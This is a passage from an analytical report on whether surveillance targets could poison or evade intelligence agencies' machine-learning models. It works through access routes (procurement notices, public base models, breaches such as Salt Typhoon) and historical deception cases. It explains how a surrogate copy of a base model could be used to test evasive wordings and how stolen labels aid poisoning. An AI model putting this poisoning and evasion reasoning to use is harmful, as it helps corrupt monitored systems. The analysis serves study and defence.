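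Taking a system's software apart is a more direct way to learn about it. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a phone app that police and officials in Xinjiang used to send information to a central surveillance platform and receive orders from it. With help from the German security company Cure53, the organisation worked out from the app's code what it did. Officials used the app to record personal details, from blood type to electricity use. It flagged behaviour such as avoiding the front door, using too much electricity, and having any of 51 internet tools on a phone, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, as suspicious.

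This gave outsiders an unusually precise list of features, but Human Rights Watch had no login and couldn't inspect the central platform. Much of the logic it could infer was simple, such as a rule to investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner. A person wrote such a rule, so false data can trigger or avoid it but can't change it. For someone in Xinjiang, the list was a guide to concealment and evasion, to the limited extent that either was possible there.

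The app sent officials to question people whom the platform had flagged and had them report whether each person seemed suspicious. If the authorities later trained a model, they could use those reports as labels. That would matter to a poisoner because the people questioned would have known exactly when an official was forming a judgment about them, and few surveillance targets know that.

### What armies ask companies to build

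Records about models are easier to find in procurement than in surveillance law, because an agency that wants a company to build something has to describe it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. The requests were public because the military wanted bids from companies outside its usual suppliers.

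Some of the notices specify the data. The military asked for systems to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business records, and for tools to gather this material by "deep web crawling and big data mining". It wanted software to translate Ukrainian, recognise the voices of leading figures in recordings, and combine images from military, civilian and foreign-owned satellites. Many requests concerned models of routine shipping traffic, built from Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts, which give each ship's identity, position and course.

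The AIS requests come closer than any other public record to what a poisoner needs. The channel is known and open, and foreign ships produce much of the data. A model of routine traffic may not need labels, so a navy could in principle repeat one of its habits until the model classed it as routine. The navy would have the sustained control over real behaviour that the eight couriers lack. But its data would be mixed with data from thousands of merchant ships, and its commanders would have to repeat the habit for months without knowing whether the Chinese military had built the model.

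That uncertainty applies to the whole collection. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no access to classified documents and found some notices too vague to categorize. A request shows what a military wanted on a certain date, but not whether a company delivered the system, whether it worked, or whether officers now use it. The notices have since disappeared from the internet, so this source may be less useful in future.

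Some of the requests would make deception harder. One was for software to pick out camouflaged personnel. Another was for four models to detect faked pictures and videos, with three test datasets to check them. Forged material would have to get past detectors like these before it could mislead anything else.

CSET's researchers nonetheless take the possibility of corrupting such systems seriously. They recommend that the United States invest in deception to counter China's growing surveillance. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. The case is strongest for open sources such as news and ship signals, which tenders describe more clearly than intercepted phone calls.

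In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, announced that it would spend up to about $700 million on data labelling. Outsiders could conclude that people, rather than software alone, would mark objects in a very large number of images. Award notices name the companies that do such work, and a foreign intelligence service can try to recruit their employees or break into their networks. An outsider can learn little from the contract about how an agency labels phone records. Any trained labeller can recognise a truck in a photograph, but would need some other knowledge of a phone's owner to label the phone "courier".

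### Owning a copy of the base model

Intelligence agencies increasingly start from a commercial language model, so some outsiders can use the same model or a close relative. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American spies. Meta opened its downloadable Llama models to US defence and intelligence users later that year, and in June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for classified work. According to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the NSA was reportedly using Claude Mythos for offensive hacking by June 2026, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

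Outsiders have much more access to some of these models than to others. Anyone who downloads Llama's weights can run the model, train it further and study the effects. A subscriber to a closed model can only send it text and read the replies, and the government's version may behave differently from the subscriber's.

A full copy of the model is useful mainly as a surrogate for testing attacks. Its owner can see how the model interprets a dialect, which allusions it misses, and how much false text it takes to change its answers in a test. This removes one obstacle from the poisoning experiments, where attacks prepared for the wrong network often failed. But even perfect knowledge of the model would improve only the last of the couriers' five probabilities, the chance of affecting the model. If it raised that invented figure from 0.4 to 1, their overall chance would rise from 3.4% to 8.4%.

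The public copy wouldn't contain whatever the agency had added. Further training changes the weights, and a system built for analysts may also include secret instructions, a database of intercepts and separate small classifiers. An outsider can't tell from the public copy whether the agency has trained the model on intercepts. Microsoft told Bloomberg that its GPT-4 service was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them, so a false phone call couldn't poison it.

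Knowing the base model therefore helps more with deception and evasion than with poisoning. A group that wants its calls to seem unimportant can test different wordings on its own copy of the model, and any wording that works will take effect as soon as the agency's model processes the real call.

Commercial models offer one other route. Their developers train them largely on public text and usually announce both the release and the approximate date at which the training data ends. An outsider therefore knows the channel and something about the timing of this first stage of training without learning any official secret. Hershkovitz's warning about public datasets applies best to this case. An attacker's false text would still have to survive the company's filtering and later training, then have the intended effect on intercepts it was never tested with. It would also reach everyone else who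 uses the model, including researchers who might discover it.

### How often the models change

Officials and companies discuss updating military models, but almost always models that analyze images or sonar. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran it, told Defense One that December that the first five days of a real deployment were vital for refining the algorithm. The local scrub, buildings and animals differed from those in the training videos, so engineers had to adjust the model on the spot.

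Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors on the US Navy's Project AMMO, says the project cut the time needed to update underwater drones' object-recognition models from six months to a few days. The Navy doesn't necessarily retrain that often, so a surveillance target who assumed it did could be badly wrong about which version of a model he faced.

Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Its founder described the footage as material for training AI. Russian soldiers who staged 1,000 hours of misleading scenes would have supplied 0.05% of the archive, and they couldn't have worked out from the published collection rate when anyone would next train a model on it.

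Those soldiers would have one advantage over the couriers, since they can often see or hear the drone filming them and so know that the channel is active. An attack on a decoy is also fairly good evidence that someone took it for real. A phone's owner gets no such signs when an agency copies his call.

There is even less public evidence about models trained on intercepts. GCHQ told its mathematicians in 2011 that algorithms had to be retrained periodically, and a Unit 8200 officer described its language model at a conference, but neither gave a schedule. No agency is known to have published a retraining interval for such a model. Phone habits don't change with the scenery, as Maven's video did, so Maven's five days are a poor guide to a courier model. Reliable labels may also arrive slowly, and an agency that learns of three new couriers a year has little reason to retrain every week.

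Static commercial models present the opposite case from Maven. If an agency replaces its language model only when a company delivers a new one, outsiders can roughly estimate the timetable from the company's announcements. But in that case the agency isn't retraining on intercepts, so knowing the date doesn't help someone who hopes to poison the model through what they say on the phone.

### Breaking into the surveillance system

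A state can also break into networks to learn about surveillance. The US government says the hacking group Salt Typhoon works for China, which denies it. By late 2024 the group had broken into AT&T, Verizon and several other American phone companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests.

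The New York Times reported that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. Chinese counterintelligence could use such a list to work out which of its spies the Americans had found, and could hope that those not on it were still unsuspected. A poisoner could learn about both selection and labels from the list, and no leaked slide or transparency report has provided comparable information.

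The confirmed theft concerned law-enforcement requests inside the United States, so a list of those requests wouldn't show whom the NSA was watching in Pakistan or what its models learned from. The list would also go out of date quickly, since an ordinary criminal wiretap order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it. If a number were missing, that would prove only that this system wasn't monitoring it.

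The stolen call records might be useful for longer. An intelligence service with a whole phone company's records can count how many people share a habit, which eight couriers can't estimate from their own phones. It could also train a surrogate model on real records, although it would still have to guess most of the labels. In the Android experiment, examples from the right population were almost as useful to the attacker as the detector's own.

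### AI models as intruders

Until recently, intrusions of this kind required a large team of skilled hackers. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that an AI model had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported the remark and an unnamed US official's confirmation that Anthropic's model had found weaknesses. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

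The official's account is narrower than Warner's. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was working for a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find flaws. Finding a weakness does not always mean getting in, and neither account explains what "almost all" covers or how much access the testers first gave the model. Warner was also repeating what someone else had told him. Still, the official confirmed the central point, that an AI model found flaws in classified systems. Nothing in either account suggests that the model reached intercepts or training data.

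An outsider would also have to reach the systems before a hacking model is any use to him. A classified network normally has no connection to the internet, so he would need an insider, an infected device or a compromised supplier. In November 2026, hackers got into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and ODNI. One of the sources for *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the breach didn't affect classified systems.

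If AI models make intrusion cheaper, armed groups stand to gain the most, because major states could already pay for skilled hackers and a group with a few thousand dollars couldn't. If such a group can run a capable model without safeguards, it might now get into a local phone company or a small contractor, where security is weaker than at an intelligence agency. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses, as the red team did, but a phone company in a poor country may be slower than an agency to fix them.

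### Whether an intruder would still choose poisoning

What an intruder learns depends on which system he breaches. The table follows from what each kind of system must contain to do its job.

| | Phone company's wiretap system | Labelling contractor | Agency's training system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Channel and selection** | Which of its numbers are monitored | Only what the agency sends for labelling | Most of what a model learns from |
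| **Labels** | Who is under suspicion, but not the label itself | Yes, for its own batches | Yes |
| **Retraining** | No | Perhaps, from delivery dates | Yes |
| **Feedback** | Whether a number joins or leaves the list | Whether an example got the wanted label | Whether the model changed |

An intruder in the wiretap system can act on what he learns faster than he could poison a model. If his own side's number is on the list of monitored numbers, he can stop using it or say something false on it that evening. But if several monitored phones fall silent in the same week, that may reveal the breach. Poisoning would expose him to the same risk for months, with a less certain reward.

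Access to the training system makes staged phone calls look even less attractive. Someone who can change the agency's files can alter labels, which solves the couriers' hardest problem. Hardt and colleagues needed to alter far fewer résumés when they could change the labels as well as the text. The intruder would still be poisoning the model, but by changing the data directly instead of through the surveillance. He could also copy the finished model and practise evading it, with the feedback that couriers lack.

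Staged calls make most sense for an intruder who can read the files but won't risk changing them. Changes may leave traces in logs and backups, and a label that contradicts the original intelligence report could expose him. If he only reads, he can learn which phones supply the innocent examples and have his own side stage calls accordingly, without touching the network again. If this raised the five invented probabilities to 1, 0.9, 0.8, 1 and 0.6, the chance of success would be about 43%, compared with 3.4% for the ignorant couriers.

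That figure holds only if the knowledge stays accurate long enough to use. An agency that discovers the breach can change its sources of labels, discard recent data and rebuild its models from older copies. An intruder who expects to be thrown out may therefore see poisoning as a way to keep some benefit, since its effects on a model can last after he loses access. This works only if the agency doesn't find out what he read, and each time he checks his progress, the agency has another chance to catch him.

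## Case histories: what targets did once they knew

A surveillance target who learns how an agency collects and labels its material still has to decide how to respond. Governments and armed groups faced that decision long before anyone trained a model on intercepts, and outsiders now know roughly what a few of them chose. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, knew more about one interception operation than almost any target has since, but it did very little with that knowledge.

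### The Berlin Tunnel

In May 1955 the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, began tapping cables that carried the telephone and teleprinter traffic of Soviet forces in Germany. They reached the cables through a 1,476-foot tunnel from West Berlin into the Soviet sector. George Blake, an MI6 officer who had taken part in the discussions from the start, was a Soviet agent. He told the Soviets about the plan in late 1953, around the time its organisers settled on a location and about 18 months before the first tap.

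The KGB therefore knew the channel, the method and the place, but it let Soviet forces keep using the cables for 11 months and 11 days. The CIA's *Berlin Tunnel* explains that the KGB did so to protect Blake. The organisers kept a list of everyone they had briefed, so if the traffic had suddenly stopped, investigators would have known where to start looking for the leak. In April 1956, after heavy rain had damaged the lines, Soviet troops dug for the fault and pretended to find the taps by accident.

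Britain caught Blake in 1961. For decades, many writers assumed that the KGB had filled the lines with false information because it would never have given away so much of the truth. CIA historian Gary Keeley, in a 2020 review of Steve Vogel's book *Betrayal in Berlin*, points out that none of them had records to support this. Most authors since 1996 have concluded that the traffic was genuine, because false messages might have alerted the listeners and put Blake in danger.

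The volume of traffic was another obstacle. The CIA and MI6 processed about 443,000 conversations from the taps. To fake even 1% of them, the KGB would have had to stage about 13 convincing calls a day for nearly a year. The officers making those calls would have needed scripts consistent with one another and with the troop movements Western observers could see. Many of them would also have had to know that the line was tapped, and any of them might have told someone else. Keeley allows that some disinformation may still have gone through, and that the question may not be settled.

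The KGB may have made one small adjustment. According to the NSA's *The Berlin Tunnel Part II*, the Soviets apparently tightened telephone security but did not change how they used their teleprinters. The article attributes this to Blake never having been told about a teleprinter flaw that let American analysts read encrypted messages. If that is right, even a spy in the planning meetings did not learn of the most valuable part of the operation. But Keeley writes that the CIA never had such a way of reading encrypted Soviet traffic, in which case the difference between the phones and the teleprinters needs another explanation.

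The KGB could judge its success by whether anyone suspected Blake. Nobody did for another five years, and he kept supplying it with documents throughout. The KGB had more trouble judging how much intelligence it had given up. Keeley thinks it underestimated both how much traffic the tunnel collected and how well the CIA and NSA could analyse it. In September 1958, more than two years after the tunnel closed and the danger seemed to be over, analysts were still working through the backlog and producing reports from calls made while the KGB kept quiet.

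Anyone who reacts to a secret learned from an insider can reveal that the insider exists. Poisoning is safer than concealment in one respect, because a staged call looks like any other, while a line that goes quiet is conspicuous. But suppose an insider at the agency told the couriers which phones supplied its innocent examples. If engineers later found false records on those phones and hardly anywhere else, they would know that someone had leaked the information.

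### The Farewell designs

In the early 1980s the United States was the target of KGB surveillance. A KGB section called Line X stole Western technology and had already obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Soviet planners had asked for. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the stolen material, gave French intelligence some 4,000 documents about the program. The French code-named him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

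Gus Weiss, an economist who worked for the National Security Council, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov's papers included a list of the technology Line X still wanted. In January 1982 he suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply items on the list after altering them to look genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and American companies helped prepare the goods.

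The list showed the CIA what the Soviets were trying to collect, so it didn't have to wonder whether they would collect its false material, which is the problem that defeats the couriers. In the five-stage calculation, the chances of collection and selection would both have been close to 1. The CIA still couldn't be sure that Soviet engineers would accept an altered chip as sound, which is the equivalent of getting the right label.

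According to Weiss, altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and other weapons.

Weiss also thought the operation would succeed even if the KGB found out about it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything else Line X had stolen. The same reasoning applies to models. An agency that discovers a few hundred false records among its intercepts can't easily tell how many more there are, and it may discard good data or stop using a good model. A surveillance target could therefore gain from having its poisoning discovered if it only wants the agency to lose confidence, but not if it wants to hide a courier.

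Weiss writes that the program "was never detected". It's hard to see how the Americans could have been sure, because they lost their best source of feedback just as the work began. Around the time of the meeting with Casey, Vetrov stabbed another KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. The investigators who arrested him later discovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him. Vetrov's job had been to assess stolen technology, so he might have been able to report whether his colleagues trusted the altered goods. Without him, the CIA could at best hear that a factory had broken down, which also happened without sabotage.

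The United States also used Vetrov's papers to stop the thefts. Casey sent his deputy to warn NATO governments, and about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were exposed or expelled. Weiss credits this with the collapse of Line X in Europe. But it also left fewer officers to carry altered designs back to Moscow, so the Americans had to trade off stopping the thefts against corrupting what was stolen.

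Vetrov's documents and the expulsions are the best-supported parts of this story. The evidence for the sabotage program is largely Weiss's account of his own idea, published in the CIA's journal. French (2020) asks in *The Secret History of a Cold War Mastermind* whether Weiss really pulled it off.

The most famous claim, that the CIA sabotaged a Siberian gas pipeline, is also the weakest. Thomas Reed, who had served on the National Security Council with Weiss, wrote in his 2004 book *At the Abyss* that the CIA had planted faulty software in the pipeline's controls. He said the software raised the pressure until the pipe blew up in the summer of 1982, in an explosion visible from space. The columnist William Safire had already spread the story in a February 2004 column, which the Taipei Times (2004) carried.

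In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the region, said he knew of only one gas explosion there in 1982, in April. A government commission had blamed the builders, who laid the pipe through a marsh without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. The pipe rose out of the ground and stretched on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that night. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Neither pipe belonged to the export line to Western Europe, and workers repaired both within a day. Another KGB veteran said the service thoroughly checked the equipment it bought secretly.

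Both veterans had a reputation to defend, but the dates support their account. Weiss put his proposal to Casey in January 1982. An explosion that April would have left about three months for the CIA to write the software and get it to the KGB, and for Soviet engineers to install it. A summer explosion would have allowed only a little longer. Weiss lists flawed turbines and a troubled tractor factory among the program's successes but doesn't mention an explosion. The story that altered designs were sold to Line X is credible even without the explosion.

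### India's nuclear tests

India learned about American surveillance from the Americans. In late 1995, US analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite pictures of Pokhran, a site in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), he showed Indian officials the pictures when they asked why he thought they were planning a test. India suspended the preparations.

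The American protest worked, but *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) notes that it may also have shown India what American intelligence could do. If so, the United States made its method less useful for next time by acting on what it knew, whereas the KGB had refused to act so that it could keep its source.

India's knowledge became unusually exact. The pictures had shown Indian scientists which signs analysts looked for, and the scientists could calculate when a satellite would pass over a particular region, according to The Week (2018). The agency couldn't keep this timetable secret because satellites move on predictable orbits. Carlini and colleagues could similarly predict when a program would copy each Wikipedia article.

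When a new government decided to test in 1998, engineers worked at Pokhran by night and put the heavy machinery back in its usual place before dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Clark adds that scientists travelled in small groups under false names, pretending to attend conferences, and wore army fatigues at the site to look like maintenance staff. Because the Americans might be listening too, people on the range used code names for the shafts, including "White House".

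Besides concealing its activity, India set up a decoy for the satellites. It prepared to launch a small anti-aircraft missile at Chandipur, a test range more than 1,000 miles away, and moved in extra equipment to make the launch look like a test of Agni, a much larger ballistic missile. Indian leaders knew the Americans always watched Agni tests. The trick depended on knowing the agency's priorities, which a country can learn from years of seeing what its rivals react to.

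India set off three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and took the US government by surprise. Until then, the strongest sign that the concealment was working was probably that the US had not repeated Wisner's protest. American officials did warn India against testing that April, but they produced no new pictures, and Best links the warnings to the election victory of a party committed to nuclear weapons. Such a sign is useful to a government that has to stay hidden for a few weeks, but a poisoner would need it for years, and an agency that had spotted his false data would have no reason to protest.

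It isn't clear how much India's own efforts contributed to its success. According to Clark, American satellites were reportedly trained on Chandipur, with little or no coverage of Pokhran. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, writes that satellite pictures could have given a warning but nobody analysed them in time. Diamond reported in *India able to evade satellites* (1998) that the first clear signs of a test arrived late on the Sunday night before it, when none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, said a great deal of collected imagery went unseen.

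If those last accounts are right, the preparations were eventually photographed, but India escaped detection because earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual and the analysts were in no hurry to look at the new ones. A model that checks every picture as it arrives would remove that delay, unless its designers had also trained it to treat pictures of Pokhran at night as unimportant.

### Hamas before October 2023

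Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, knew about Israeli surveillance in more general terms. Like everyone in Gaza, it could assume that Israel listened to its phones. It may also have learned some details from a failed Israeli operation in 2018, when soldiers entered Khan Yunis to plant listening devices. Israel later bombed some of the equipment, but Hamas recovered the rest and worked out Israeli methods from it, probably with Iranian help, according to reports cited by The Jerusalem Post.

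Hamas responded to surveillance mainly with concealment. Brown and Cohen of CNN reported that a small cell spent two years planning the attack of 7 October 2023, using phone lines in the tunnels under Gaza that Israel could not track. A retired Israeli general told PBS's *Hamas attack raises questions about readiness of Israel's intelligence agencies* that militants had "gone back to the Stone Age" and held sensitive discussions without phones or computers, in rooms protected against eavesdropping. The Associated Press' *Hamas got around Israel's surveillance prowess by going dark* (2023) reached the same conclusion within days of the attack. Most of the fighters learned of the attack only that morning. The first order, sent before 4 a.m., told men from the regular training sessions to go to dawn prayers, according to The Irish Times' *Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack*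 (2023).

Some reports go further and suggest that Hamas staged conversations for Israel to overhear. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Israeli officials had believed Hamas commanders who said, on channels they knew Israel was monitoring, that they weren't preparing for battle. If so, Hamas did what the couriers would do when they let the agency overhear a false plan.

The evidence for staging is thin. It consists mostly of Israeli officials' impressions after the attack, and officials who have just failed to prevent a disaster may prefer to credit the enemy's skill rather than admit a simple mistake. No recording, script or participant's account has become public. The reassuring phone calls also have a simpler explanation. Hamas told so few people about the plan that most of its members could sincerely say no war was coming, and they would have been more convincing than callers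 who were acting.

The SIM cards make a better comparison with poisoning. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, 45 SIM cards were switched on in Gaza. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed them but played them down because a similar number had come on at the same time the year before, according to a summary of its inquiry reported by Michigan Public (2025). Officials who met that night noted that such activity occurred every few weeks, according to Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*. Israel Hayom's *The signs were there* (2024) adds that Shin Bet had seen it several times before, including at Passover 2022, and had each time put it down to a Hamas drill.

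Those earlier judgments were reasonable, since no attack had followed, but they led the analysts to treat a burst of SIM card activations as normal. A model trained on the same events would have learned to do the same, even though its data was correctly labelled. Hamas could cause this by rehearsing the attack often enough, without knowing anything about Israel's software.

Hamas probably dulled the alarm by accident when it trained with the Israeli SIM cards. Israel Hayom reports that it wanted the cards because they would work inside Israel, where its fighters would need calls and mobile internet. The Jerusalem Post later reported, citing the journalist Ronen Bergman, that the cards themselves came from an Israeli espionage operation intended to give warning of an attack. If Hamas had known that, it would have been taking an extraordinary risk by switching them on hours before the attack.

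Whatever Hamas intended, it had better feedback than most surveillance targets because it could watch the border. Some reports say it had planned to attack at Passover but called this off when it saw Israeli forces moving. In the early hours of 7 October, Israeli commanders reportedly decided against raising the alert on the ground, partly because Hamas would notice. Shin Bet sent one team south, which was far too small. Like the KGB in Berlin, Israel held back to avoid revealing what it knew, but in Israel's case the result was disastrous.

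### Jihadists after Snowden

Hamas's knowledge came from its own long experience. The Snowden documents gave thousands of people new information on the same day in June 2013, which made it possible to compare their behavior before and after. In 2014, two American companies that monitor online threats made this comparison for jihadists and reached opposite conclusions.

Recorded Future reported in *How Al-Qaeda Uses Encryption Post-Snowden* that three jihadist organisations had released new encryption programs in September, November and December 2013, within months of the first leaks. It concluded that the leaks had sped up innovation.

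Three programs are very few to base a conclusion on, and their significance depends on how often new ones had appeared before. If jihadists had been releasing one every three years, the chance of seeing three or more in the next six months would be about 1 in 1,500, and something must have changed. But another program, Asrar al-Dardashah, had come out in February 2013, four months before the leaks. If the pace had already risen to one every four months, three or more would appear in half a year by chance about one time in five. Programmers may also have started work on the September release before anyone had heard of Snowden. Recorded Future counted releases, so its study couldn't show how many people used the programs. Critics of the finding were also quick to mention that the company's investors included In-Q-Tel, a firm that finances technology for American intelligence agencies.

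Flashpoint studied jihadist web forums for *Measuring the Impact of the Snowden Leaks on the Use of Encryption by Online Jihadists*. It found that jihadists' underlying encryption methods had hardly changed, and that the main advance was extending them to instant messages and mobile phones. Forum users had shown more interest in encryption when a new jihadist program came out than when newspapers published NSA documents. Flashpoint suggested that the leaks had merely confirmed what the users already suspected.

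A forum is a poor place to look for the most cautious people, because anyone who took the leaks seriously might have stopped posting. Flashpoint would have counted that silence as a lack of interest. Its study was also about encryption, so it would have missed a commander who gave up his phone and hired a courier.

The two findings conflict less than the companies' conclusions do, because new programs can appear while most people carry on as before. US officials said at the time that some of their targets had changed their habits, but they didn't publish evidence that outsiders could check. All of these claims are about concealment. Neither company looked for people who had started to say false things on monitored lines, and they couldn't have found them by studying public forums and software releases.

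### Flooding the listeners

Some people have tried to spoil surveillance without knowing much about it. On 21 October 1999, activists held Jam Echelon Day. Echelon was the popular name for a network that the United States and its allies used to intercept satellite communications, and press reports said that its computers searched messages for suspicious words. The activists asked people everywhere to send emails full of such words, hoping to overload the network.

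In 2013 the American artist Benjamin Grosser automated the idea with ScareMail, a browser extension for Gmail that added a nonsensical story to the end of every email. It generated the stories from Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, replacing many of the words with ones that might interest the NSA. Grosser reasoned that if every email looked alarming, searching for alarming emails would be pointless.

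No public evidence shows that either project affected an agency. The organisers had no way to measure any effect, and no agency has reported a problem. Both projects also relied on a guess that agencies selected communications by looking for suspicious words. That guess was at least partly wrong, since the Section 702 program and one of GCHQ's main systems used selectors instead.

An agency that did search for words could have coped with ScareMail. Its analysts would have had to rank the matches anyway, and a few more at the bottom of the list would have added little work. ScareMail's stories also came from one generator and always appeared at the end of the email, so they would have been easy to strip out. Even 10,000 users sending 50 emails each a day would have produced only half a million messages a day, when people worldwide were sending more than 100 billion.

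Researchers have tested a related idea with TrackMeNot, a browser extension released in 2006 that hides a person's web searches among automatically generated ones. Peddinti and Saxena reported in 2010 that a search engine with a short record of someone's earlier searches could use ordinary machine-learning software to pick out many of the real ones, because the false searches, though numerous enough, didn't look like that person's. Eight couriers who flood a network with random calls would have the same problem.

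### Which cases become public

The table sorts the cases by response. "Silence" means the target kept its knowledge to itself and let its real communications continue.

| Surveillance target | Source of its knowledge | How exact it was | Response | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGB, 1955–56 | A spy in MI6 | The cables and the method | Silence | Nobody suspected the spy |
| United States, from 1982 | A KGB officer's documents | A list of what the collectors wanted | Deception | Little, after the officer's arrest |
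| India, 1998 | American pictures and satellite orbits | Times of collection and signs analysts sought | Concealment and deception | No new protest |
| Hamas, to 2023 | Experience, and probably captured devices | General | Concealment; deception is unproven | No large troop movements |
| Jihadists, from 2013 | Published leaks | General | Concealment, to a disputed extent | None known |
| Jam Echelon Day and ScareMail | Press reports | Vague | Flooding | None |

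The KGB and the CIA both learned what they knew from insiders, but they responded in opposite ways. The KGB wanted to protect its spy and thought the lost conversations would do it little harm. The CIA was losing valuable technology, and Weiss expected to gain even if the deception was discovered. India and Hamas had to mislead their watchers only until a fixed date. Poisoning is poorly suited to such a deadline, because a model may not learn from the false data until the date has passed.

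No target in these cases has been shown to have poisoned a trained model, but the cases are weak evidence of how common poisoning is. In 1955, the CIA had people listening to Soviet phone calls, so there was no model to poison. Human analysts also examined the satellite pictures of Pokhran. Of the targets with detailed or long-standing knowledge of the surveillance, only Hamas faced an agency known to have trained models on the communications of the people it watched, and the published accounts of that case describe misled officers rather than poisoned models.

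The cases are also a biased selection. Outsiders heard about them because someone defected, a government opened its files, or something happened that nobody could hide, such as a nuclear explosion or an invasion. Even then, the details could take a long time to emerge. Keeley calculates that the first fairly complete and accurate account of the Berlin Tunnel appeared 41 years after its discovery. A target that had successfully poisoned a model would keep quiet so that the effect would last, and the agency wouldn't know. If the agency did find out, it would probably keep quiet too, to avoid revealing that the method worked.

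Failures would be just as hard to see. If an armed group staged a thousand calls and the agency discarded them all, neither side would have anything to report. We would therefore expect no known cases whether poisoning were common and successful, common and useless, or never tried. The Berlin Tunnel shows the risk of guessing what happened. The KGB had known about the taps, and writers couldn't believe it had left them alone. For more than 30 years, they described a Soviet deception that probably never took place.

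## Costs: poisoning against concealment, evasion and traditional deception

A surveillance target that knew enough to poison a model would still need a reason to do it. The couriers could instead leave their phones at home, change their habits or let the agency overhear a false plan. To compare these choices, they would have to estimate how much advance intelligence, money and staff each one requires, how much true information it gives away, and how much it disrupts their own communications. They would also need to know how soon it works, how they could tell, how long the benefit lasts, and what they lose if the agency finds out. Traditional deception is the best documented on these points, because governments wrote up their wartime operations and later opened the files.

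### The price of being believed

According to the historian Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, Britain's security service turned 120 German agents into double agents. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee, under the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, coordinated what the agents told Germany.

Most of what a double agent sent had to be true or harmless. The committee's first instructions, quoted by HistoryNet, were to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information" to hold the enemy's confidence. Masterman later wrote that a lie needs "a firm foundation of previous truth", a remark quoted in the Kirkus review of his book.

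An American case shows how long it could take to lay that foundation. Cowden's *A Pioneering Experiment* describes how the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, ran Juan Frutos, a Spaniard who had been reporting on Cherbourg harbour for the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. American officers arrested him in July 1944 and had him transmitting again by 25 July. They first used him to pass false military information five months later, on 27 December, when he sent misleading figures about the nets that protected merchant ships from torpedoes.

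Meanwhile, a committee had to approve each piece of true information he sent, and it refused anything that might endanger Allied operations. Frutos had to explain to the Germans why he couldn't describe troops crossing the harbour in plain sight. His excuses made his messages so long that his handlers became alarmed.

The operation needed few specialists. On D-Day, the American unit for such agents had three officers and four enlisted men, and by the spring of 1945 it was running 15 agents besides Frutos. Many other people had to help, though, including the committee members who checked the messages and the commanders who decided which secrets they could give away.

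A poisoner doesn't have to win trust the way a traditional deceiver does, since training a model doesn't involve checking why a caller knows so little about the harbour. But the couriers need the agency to label certain phones "not a courier", and it is unlikely to give that label to a phone with no ordinary history. Someone has to spend months calling real relatives on the phone and carrying it to a real job, which gives the agency a record of that person's life.

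### Reading the enemy's reaction

Masterman's committee could often learn from decrypted messages whether the Germans believed a lie. An agent radioed his report to an Abwehr officer, who passed it to headquarters in the Enigma cipher, and codebreakers at Bletchley Park decrypted the officer's message. The same traffic exposed newly arrived spies who might have contradicted the agent. By July 1942, according to HistoryNet, decoded messages had confirmed that Britain controlled the entire German network in the country.

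Juan Pujol García, code-named GARBO, was the most famous of the double agents. With his case officer, he invented 28 sub-agents and helped persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were a prelude to a bigger attack near Calais. Andrew recounts that four weeks after D-Day, MI5 could tell Churchill "for a fact" that the Germans had meant to move divisions from Calais to Normandy and had then stopped or recalled them.

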